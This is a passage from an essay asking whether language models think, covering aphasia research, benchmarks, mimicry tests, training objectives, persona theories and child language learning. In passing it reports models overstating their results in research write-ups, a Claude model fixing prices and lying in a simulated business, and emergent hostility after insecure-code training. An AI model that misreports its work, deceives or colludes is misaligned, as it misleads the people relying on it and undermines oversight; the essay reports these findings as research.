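Someone who holds that thought comes in degrees can still set a minimum, for instance that a state must contribute to several different inferences. They then don't have to say that even a thermostat thinks a little. Davidson's argument also fits this view better than he allowed. If a belief about trees requires enough related beliefs, but no particular one, a system can have more or fewer of them.

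### Could language be enough?

A language model handles far more subjects than Othello-GPT, but perhaps its competence is still narrow because it is limited to words. Neuroscience seems to support this worry. *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that the brain handles language and reasoning separately. Researchers can find a person's language areas by scanning their brain while they read sentences and then strings of nonsense words, and looking for the areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond weakly or not at all when the same person does arithmetic or solves logic problems, which mainly engage other networks.

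People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, provide a different kind of evidence. Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but Numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom, so they would not have been able to tell "Louise called Abdel" from "Abdel called Louise". But they could still tell 12 − 5 from 5 − 12, and they could do sums with brackets. Other people with severe aphasia can work out causes and effects, or what someone else believes. All of them had used language for decades before their injuries, so their abilities might have needed language to develop, even though they don't need it now.

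Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using the language to get things done. Formal competence includes knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". Working out from a conversation where someone left the keys takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. They judged that the models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but were inconsistent at functional tasks. They expected that improvement on functional tasks would require something beyond word prediction, such as specialised training or separate modules.

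Their distinction is a good reason not to treat fluency as evidence of thought, since the men with aphasia reasoned without fluent language and early language models wrote fluent nonsense.

The brain evidence shows that some thinking happens without language, but that is compatible with other thinking happening in language. For example, someone who works through a written proof is reasoning with sentences, even if they use different brain areas to read the sentences and to check the logic.

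A language model is also not a copy of the brain's language areas. It is called a language model because it learned to predict text, but that text includes sums, computer code and proofs as well as conversation, and nothing in the training limits the weights to grammar. Like a person, Claude seems to have one set of processes that produces fluent language and another that does much of the reasoning, since suppressing its J-space damaged two-step reasoning far more than fluent writing.

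### How narrow are current systems?

Descartes's prediction looks much weaker now than it did a few years ago. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large grid. The models proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid, so no such method exists for it. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

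Models have also improved at tasks where they must work out the rules themselves. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into small game-like environments without instructions, so it tests what Wu calls choosing one's own observations. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

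The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), so the model still falls short on most projects.

Models also seem to be weak at invention, at least in AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

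Current models are neither narrow nor fully general, and their abilities are distributed differently from a person's. We would expect a human mathematician who could prove VP ≠ VNP to manage most freelance jobs after some training.

None of these scores measures how a system gets its results. A man with aphasia who can do sums but not follow a sentence is still thinking about the sums, and Block's lookup table could chat about anything without thinking. Breadth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. It is still useful evidence, because each new kind of task a system can do makes it less likely that the system has a ready-made routine for everything it does. But a broad system could be a large collection of narrow ones that don't fit together, like the championship network's rules for Othello.

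The test that exposed that network also works on language models. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. They then gave it two different sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. Its verdicts matched on every statement tested in only 21% of cases. The puzzle results alone would not have revealed this inconsistency. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the 21% figure may not apply to them.

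## Does a model trained to predict human writing think, or only imitate people thinking?

Language models learned to write reasoning from human text, and many people take this as a reason to deny that the models think. The objection can mean three things. One version concerns evidence, since a system trained on human reasoning will write things that sound like reasoning whether or not it thinks. Another concerns mechanism, since learning by prediction may affect how a model works. The third is that nothing with this origin can think, however well it works inside.

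These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a witness read the police file before describing a burglar. An accurate description is then only weak evidence that the witness saw him, and the testimony may repeat phrases from the file, but the witness may still have seen him. The claim that the wrong origin rules out thought is like saying that a perfect banknote is a forgery if the central bank didn't print it. Unlike the claims about evidence and mechanism, it needs a theory on which history is essential to thought, and some philosophers defend such theories.

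### Why human-like talk is weak evidence

How strongly a piece of text supports the view that its writer thinks depends on how likely an unthinking writer would be to produce it:

odds after reading = odds before × P(text | it thinks) / P(text | it doesn't think)

Suppose someone is 50% confident that a language model thinks. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 99% of thinking systems would write sensible-sounding reasoning, and so would 90% of unthinking systems trained on human text. Reading such reasoning from the model should raise the person's confidence to about 52%. If only 5% of unthinking systems would write it, the same reasoning should raise their confidence to about 95%.

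Some of what models write about themselves clearly comes from human text and not from any fact about the model. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives several examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's thinking, with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

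The same problem affects phrases like "wait, let me check". People write them when they are checking something, so a model trained on human text will write them in similar places. They are better evidence of checking if the model then finds a mistake and corrects it.

None of this counts against the view that models think. A thinking system that had learned from people would use the same expressions.

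### Tests that a good mimic would fail

Researchers can get around this problem by setting tasks where the familiar continuation is wrong. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving any examples of correct output. In one experiment, they compared three requests for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for one in English, but included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list.

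| Request | GPT-4o | Qwen, with thinking | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English story, with the list in the prompt | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Story in the new language | 56.6% | 62.9% | 70.7% |

In the last two rows, the same list had very different effects depending on what the prompt said it was for, which would not have happened if the models had only repeated what they had just read. The small rise in the second row suggests that just reading the list also had some influence. A version of Llama without post-training showed no reliable difference between the last two requests.

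In the hardest translation task, the correct answer had no characters in common with the prompt, and some models still produced it exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that the models form abstractions based on the meaning of an instruction, but they don't claim that this amounts to human understanding or even reasoning. Their caution seems right, since writing odd letter pairs on request takes little inference. Models' gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is much stronger evidence of reasoning, because the problems were new and the models had no solutions to copy.

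The other way to address the problem is to look inside the model. Training on human text makes human-like output likely, but many inner processes could produce that output. For example, researchers found a state for "spider" in Claude that they could swap for "ant". A system that had only memorised phrases about webs and the number eight would have had no such state.

A model's internal states can also conflict with what it writes. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which a simple classifier used the internal states of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A model may therefore contain the information that a statement is false and still write it, perhaps because the falsehood is common in its training text. As with other probes, though, the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information.

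### What shaped a system and what it does

Many people infer how language models must work from how they learn. David Leslie, for example, quoted by Keller and Eisenmann, writes that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". The blogger Scott Alexander argues against this inference in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026).

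Alexander mainly compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains by favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce. Someone working on a maths problem is thinking about maths, not about sex or how a good grade might lead to a good job and then to children. A monk can even decide never to reproduce, using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Similarly, training keeps changes to a model's weights that improve next-token prediction, but it doesn't follow that the model solves a problem by looking up which words tend to occur together.

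The same training objective can produce different mechanisms. Marks and colleagues imagine a text containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. A model can predict the next digits by recalling them or by multiplying. There are 81,000 pairs of a three-digit and a two-digit number, and many more pairs of longer numbers, so a model that finds a general method for multiplying will predict such texts better than one that relies on recall.

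Alexander's example is Anthropic's research on how Claude decides where to break a line, which is itself a token-prediction task. The model represents its position in the line as points on a curve that winds through a six-dimensional space, and it rotates such curves to compare the position with the line's length. Nobody could have worked out this method just from knowing that Anthropic had trained Claude to predict tokens.

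Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution mixes two levels. Evolution built the brain's learning methods, so its closest counterpart is the company that designs a model. Next-token prediction would correspond to the way a brain learns during a person's life. For this second comparison, Alexander relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. If the theory is right, people are predictors in nearly the same sense as language models. The main argument doesn't need this theory, though, because evolution already shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a system that does something else.

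As one reader commented at Astral Codex Ten, the argument doesn't show that models are as intelligent as people, only that "it's just a next token predictor" is no reason to deny that they are. A lookup table trained to predict text would also be a next-token predictor.

A good objection is that evolution and pretraining reward different things. An animal that misjudges a tiger's leap is no safer if its neighbours would have made the same mistake. But if most people who write about a topic get it wrong, pretraining rewards a model for getting it wrong too, because that helps it predict their texts. One might therefore expect pretraining to favour sounding like people, even where evolution would favour getting the world right.

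This difference is real, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to reason. A model can better predict a textbook, a marked exam or an argument between two people if it can work out both the right answer and the likely mistakes. The objection does show that a model may have an ability but not use it when the text so far makes a mistake more likely. It also suggests that the training objective should leave traces in the model.

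### Traces of next-word prediction

The best evidence of such traces comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the ones before it.) They argue that to understand a language model, we should look at the problem it was trained to solve. The same approach works for animals. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. Human bodies also have such traces, such as back pain from walking upright on a frame that evolved for four legs.

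McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Moving each letter back one place gives the only correct answer.

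They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode three kinds of sentence written in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Some came from news stories, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others had unlikely words swapped in, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The least likely were these odd sentences with most of their words in random order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences but only 13% of the scrambled ones. Its mistakes often made more sense than the right answer. For instance, it turned "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" into "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

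Bayes' rule explains why one would expect this:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second how likely the answer is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor doesn't matter. But suppose a model is slightly unsure of the code. If the right sentence fits five times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times as likely in English, the wrong one wins by 4 to 1. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models calculate these two factors separately.)

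The size of the shift mattered even more. People often use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The other shifts are rare. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. Other pairs of tasks followed the same pattern:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
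| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Texts mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both, with 82% and 80%. So its trouble with reverse alphabetical order wasn't a general difficulty with sorting things backwards.

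People also find familiar sequences easier, and most of us recite the alphabet more easily forwards than backwards. But a person who can count back one letter or three can also count back two. GPT-4 probably had no general method for shift ciphers, since it failed at a shift of two. The suspicion that a model is only reproducing familiar patterns seems largely correct here. However, the models had to answer without written steps, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely cases are harder for models, not impossible.

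A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. The model joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time. But it used far more tokens on the second letters, so the rare task still seemed harder for it. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", the model again did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. Likely sentences also remained easier, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely.

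Newer models still make mistakes that seem to come from patterns in familiar text. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its thinking that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to such simple questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

The training objective therefore does affect how models work. Alexander can accept this, because he expects differences between people and models to come from what each had to predict. But a bias towards likely answers is compatible with reasoning. Someone reading smudged handwriting uses both the shapes on the page and a sense of what the writer probably meant. They will sometimes misread an unusual name, but they can still read. The bias counts against reasoning where, as with the shift of 2, it suggests that the model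 has no general method.

### What rewards for correct answers change

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers can then reward it for answers that are checked and found correct, as DeepSeek-AI did, whether or not a person would have written the same thing. Imitating human writing is then only part of its training. Its reasoning doesn't have to sound human either. DeepSeek's model, for example, mixed English and Chinese.

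Researchers disagree about whether these rewards teach models anything new. Some think the rewards only make a model choose more reliably among methods it had already learned, while others think they lead it to combine old skills into new ones. The question is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what their training text contained.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the moves in chess games that people had played online. They then trained the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, so the models' chain of thought consisted of chess moves instead of words. Finally, they had the models solve chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

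On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, the rewards sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But they sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. This may explain why the models became much better at solving a puzzle on the first try, while the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries hardly changed. The models also learned to consider more alternatives, but not to look further ahead.

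A reward can only strengthen something that the model tries. If a model gives the right move a probability of 1%, the chance that it appears at least once in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15

so over thousands of puzzles even rare good moves will earn rewards. A move that the model never makes will not. This gives human data a lasting influence. Shen and colleagues found that the better a model had learned to predict people's games, the better it solved puzzles after the same amount of training with rewards. They saw the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text.

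So rewards for correct answers do more than refine a model's imitation of people, since they can make it prefer moves it would hardly ever have chosen when predicting them. But this training builds on what the model learned by predicting people, and it can entrench the model's mistakes. These models were small and knew only chess, and much larger models with more training may move further from what they first learned.

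### When a model plays a character

So far, simulating thought has mostly meant reproducing the process of thinking, as a program might by simulating a brain. But people also say that a model simulates a thinker the way a novelist or actor portrays one. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

Since 2022, several writers have developed this idea by calling a language model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, the things it simulates. On this view, the network is a little like the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike without having anyone's goals. The same network can continue the detective's speech and then the murderer's. A very good predictor can also portray a fool accurately, including the fool's mistakes, so a foolish answer doesn't always mean the network couldn't give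 a better one.

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and cognitive science, and colleagues proposed a related account in which a chatbot plays a role. On this account, words like "believes" and "wants" apply to the character and need not be literally true of the network. The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor has a life and aims offstage, and a network may have neither.

Marks and colleagues develop the idea into the persona selection model. During pretraining, a network learns to portray many kinds of people and fictional characters, because predicting their words requires some grasp of what they believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, a helpful character called the Assistant that users mainly talk to.

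Some effects of training support this account. When researchers train a model to write insecure code that users haven't asked for, it may also start to express a wish to harm humans. The two behaviours have little in common except that the same sort of person might do both. If the training prompts ask for insecure code, the wider change doesn't occur. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never been shown an example of Pangolin doing so.

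One internal feature that makes GPT-4o behave badly after such training is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, so post-training seems to reuse descriptions of people that the model learned from text. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an assistant does. At one extreme, the network could have aims of its own and play the Assistant to further them. At the other, it could have no aims and simply run the character, as an operating system runs a program.

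### Portraying grief and portraying a proof

If a chatbot is a character, its thinking might be no more real than Sherlock Holmes's. Holmes makes deductions in the stories, but he doesn't exist, so nobody actually makes them. Whether this comparison works depends on what the character is doing.

A novelist can portray a grieving man without grieving. The novelist needs to know what the man might say and do, such as laying two places for dinner. The scene can be convincing even though nobody feels any grief. Similarly, a model could describe itself as sad or excited, or express surprise when it finds a mistake, without feeling any of these emotions.

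A novelist can't portray a mathematician finding a new proof, with every step on the page, unless someone works out the steps. The novelist could write that the mathematician "covered the board with symbols and sat down, satisfied", or fill a page with impressive nonsense. Most readers would accept either as a portrayal of the mathematician, but neither would contain a proof. If the proof on the page is valid and new, the work of finding it must have happened somewhere, and the character can't have done it.

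Marks and colleagues discuss how the same limit can cause mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know better. Likewise, an Assistant may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because the network can't count them, even though the character is supposed to be competent. A character can seem wiser or kinder than its author, but it can't correctly solve a problem its author can't solve, except by luck or with outside help.

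This argument applies only to work that is both new and correct. A model may have seen a familiar proof in training, and it can imitate the style of a proof while getting the mathematics wrong. A proof checker such as Lean can catch the errors, but a system might still find a valid proof by blindly trying combinations of symbols. That is impractical for long proofs because there are too many combinations, just as Block's table would have too many entries to fit in the universe. A system could, however, combine search with learned habits. Whether that counts as thought depends on how the system chooses its steps and whether its states are about anything, and calling the mathematician a fictional character doesn't settle either question.

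Many other cases fall between grief and proof. A model can portray a nervous chess champion without being nervous, but it has to find good moves if the character is to beat a strong opponent. Wanting is harder to classify. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The model may not have cared about profit, and the ambitious manager may have been only a role, but it still had to plan around the other sellers' actual replies.

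When a novelist works out a proof for a character, people credit the novelist with the reasoning. By the same standard, the ability to reason belongs to the network together with the text it writes and rereads. The character the network plays affects how it uses that ability. For example, a model asked to play a pupil who is bad at subtraction may write that 23 − 20 = 7, even though it could easily have written 3.

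## How does a model's training compare with human inheritance and upbringing?

People also learn to reason partly by copying others, so learning from human text doesn't by itself set a language model apart from us. But copying is only one part of a person's history.

| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A genome, which guides how the brain grows | A design and a learning method that engineers chose, with random starting weights |
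| Learned | What they see, hear, feel and do over many years | Mostly text, in an order the model doesn't choose |
| Received from others | A language, number words, stories, methods, corrections | Nearly all of that text |
| Source of goals | Hunger, pain, curiosity and a liking for company, and later much else | Ratings, checked answers and the user's prompt |

### What a genome can hold

A new network with random weights can't do anything useful, while a colt can walk within hours of birth. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

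But a human genome is far too small to list the connections in a brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, which takes 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Specifying which neuron a synapse leads to takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 36.5 bits, so a full list needs

10¹⁴ × 36.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

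Specifying every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if every base pair were devoted to the brain. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. Human genes must therefore specify rules for wiring a brain. A single rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a grid of any size. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome could specify every connection.

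The calculation rules out a complete list of connections, but it doesn't show that we inherit little. Many different wirings would presumably work about equally well, and 6 billion bits can encode many rules. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much a small set of rules can achieve. They trained a network to generate the weights of another network, which recognises handwritten digits and has about 600,000 weights. The first network was about 322 times smaller than the second. The generated network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network.

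This head start didn't always help with other tasks. A network that began with the compressed rules for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that began at random. In a test with a larger network and colour photographs, some of the compressed layers did help the network learn to read house numbers. So inherited structure can help later learning, but only if it suits the new task.

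In animals, inheritance and learning usually work together. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is therefore innate, but each map depends on where the rat has been. Zador suggests that children may learn language in a similar way, with inherited circuits that make it easy to pick up the grammar and vocabulary of whatever language they hear.

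### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" in a text reposted by MarketNews. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to predict the large amount of text on the internet, which gives it a starting point for later training. Zador similarly suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training networks on labelled examples.

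Pretraining resembles evolution in what it achieves. It turns a network with random weights into one that can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, much as evolution produced brains that learn some things quickly.

Comparing pretraining to evolution works less well for what the network acquires. As Alexander points out at Astral Codex Ten, a genome can't contain the vocabulary of your native language or your mother's face. Pretraining supplies vocabulary, along with the capital of Mongolia and the rules of chess. Evolution also changes brains only indirectly, through genes that animals pass on if they survive and reproduce. Training adjusts each weight directly, which is more like how experience changes synapses. And when developers copy a trained model, the copy gets every weight, without a bottleneck like the genome.

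In those respects pretraining resembles childhood, and the resemblance would be closer if children also learn by prediction, as the theory of predictive coding holds. There is some evidence that people predict words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which a word's surprisal, the penalty a language model would get for it in pretraining, helped predict how long people take to read the word, how their eyes move and how their brains respond. However, this doesn't show that children learn language by predicting words. A child who learned by prediction would also be predicting their own sensations, including the results of their own movements, as well as other people's sentences.

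Pretraining is not much like either inheritance or upbringing. It has to provide some of what humans get from both evolution and childhood, using material that comes from culture. Comparing a model's training text only with what one child hears is therefore somewhat unfair, because the child also benefits from its ancestors' experience. But the genomic bottleneck limits how much inheritance can explain the difference in data, since the genome carries at most 6 billion bits of that experience to the child, and none of them are English words.

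### Millions of words and trillions of tokens

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. The larger of the two models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, as is typical in English, that is roughly 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many as a child hears by 13. At 7 million words a year, a child would need about 3.5 million years to hear that many.

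These figures are rough, because developers divide text into tokens differently. The 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) would have been more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. Some models also need less text than DeepSeek's. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that is competitive with leading open-weight models after about 8.5 trillion tokens, which is still tens of thousands of times what a child hears.

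BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on 10 million or 100 million words. The 2026 competition keeps those limits for English and adds a track that also covers Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The winning models in the first competition, in 2023, did better on its tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words.

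One common test, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score close to 90%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best BabyLM score is 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. That model learned partly by filling in gaps using the words on both sides. Among the models in their review that only predicted the next word, the best scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

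Small models can therefore learn a lot of grammar from a child's quantity of words, but the comparison still favours them in one way. Most of them go through the text several times. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of practice, while a child hears each conversation once. (The organisers of the first competition replied that people also replay some experiences in memory.)

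Models don't seem to benefit consistently from the kind of language children hear. In one study, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and models learn differently. There is evidence that speech addressed to children helps them learn English, though Tsimane children in Bolivia are rarely spoken to directly.

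Most of these results are about grammar. They don't show how much text a model would need to learn to reason. Most of the evidence of reasoning comes from models with far more training.

### Innate grammar

Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is a reason to think this difference in data matters. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such questions could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". But with "The dog that is barking is hungry", this rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule is to move the "is" that belongs to the main clause.

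Children rarely hear sentences that would distinguish these rules. By one estimate, such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, and parents don't explain the correct rule. Yet children learn it, so Chomsky concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested whether small transformers could learn four rules of English without seeing sentences that directly show them. They trained the transformers on a mixture of speech and simple writing with those sentences removed. With 10 million words, the transformers already did better than chance on all four rules, so they must have learned something from indirect evidence. But on two of the rules they did only slightly better than chance.

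| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | 55.7% | 51.9% | 38% (ages 3–4) | 80% (ages 4–5) |
| Who "herself" refers to | 52.8% | 73.1% | 57.5% (age 4) | 89.4% (age 6) |

The children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the models only compared two sentences, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The 100-million-word models also saw the direct evidence. But the children clearly improved more with less data. Putting direct examples back into the smaller training sets didn't consistently help the models. Built-in biases, such as a preference for tree-like sentence structure, improved the models' grammar in general but had mixed effects on these rules.

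Yang and colleagues conclude that such rules can be learned without innate grammar, but that a learner needs something their models lack to learn as efficiently as a child. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical, saying the results neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument because no model has yet learned these rules reliably from the amount of language a child receives. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis. A score of 55.7% shows that the text contains some usable evidence, but a child who got questions right that often would not have learned the rule.

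If Chomsky is right about children, inborn knowledge of grammar explains how they can learn a language from so few words. A system trained on more words may not need that knowledge, and GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored over 90% on every part of the test by Yang and colleagues. A person who took 50 years to learn a rule would still know it, so needing more words to learn a rule doesn't mean a model hasn't learned it.

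Children may be born with some grasp of objects, numbers and other people, and someone could also argue that a model that has to get these from text never gets the real thing. But that innate structure had to come from somewhere too, and Zador describes evolution as another way of extracting regularities from the world, over a much longer time than one life. If a brain can acquire a grasp of objects because animals that misjudged them died, it isn't obvious why a network couldn't acquire one through training. Experiments on models' internal states can help show whether text contains enough information for this.

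### Learning by acting

Children help choose what they learn from. They drop spoons, ask why, and go back to whatever puzzled them. During pretraining, a model can't stop to try an exercise or skip a page it already understands. A student who had to read a library in random order at a fixed speed would learn much less than one who could choose the order and pace.

Acting also helps distinguish causes from things that merely go together. A barometer falls before a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down will find that the weather doesn't change. A system that only watches barometers could easily mistake the falling needle for a cause of the storm.

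This is a good explanation of why models need so much data, and perhaps of some of their mistakes. But text also contains the results of other people's actions. Most of us know that smoking causes cancer without running a trial, and a model can read about the barometer and the finger. After pretraining, models also do some learning by acting. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, the model tries things and the results change its weights. It usually can't keep learning this way while people use it. A mathematician who works on a problem for a month knows more mathematics afterwards, even if they don't solve it, while most models start the next conversation with the same weights.

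People who are paralysed from an early age can grow up to reason well, so thinking doesn't depend on moving objects around. But they still direct their attention and ask questions, so they aren't passive in the way a model is during pretraining.

### Saying "I'm hungry"

A child says "I'm hungry" when they are hungry. A network trained to predict recordings of a family at home would learn to produce "I'm hungry" when people tend to say it, such as shortly before dinner. If engineers gave the network a signal for its own low battery, it would learn to ignore the signal, because its battery level is unrelated to when the people in the recordings get hungry.

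The best argument that learning by prediction differs from childhood in a way that matters is that a child's words are connected to the child's own states and needs from the start. A text predictor learns the words without that connection, so when it writes "I'm hungry", the sentence doesn't report anything in the model.

The argument works for sentences about the speaker, but it is much weaker for sentences such as "23 − 20 = 3", which is true whoever writes it. A network can predict the 3 by doing the subtraction, and its own needs are irrelevant. The same is true of most of the reasoning people ask models to do.

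The argument only covers pretraining, even for sentences about the speaker. In pretraining, a model learns "Wait, I made a mistake" just as something people write. Once a developer starts rewarding correct answers, the model does better if it writes this when its own working contains a mistake, so later training can connect the words to the model's own situation. Models can also report some of their internal states. For example, Claude named rugby instead of soccer after researchers swapped its internal representations of the two. None of this gives a model hunger, but it means that what a model says about itself needn't always be a copy of what people say about themselves.

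Humans and models still get their goals from different sources. Evolution fixed many of the things that people find rewarding, and parents can't simply change them. Most children, for example, want to play together without being made to. Developers can choose what to reward in a model. For *DeepSeek-V4*, they trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on examples and then with rewards suited to each area. They then trained a single model to imitate them all. Its aims, if it has any, depend on what the developers wanted it to do.

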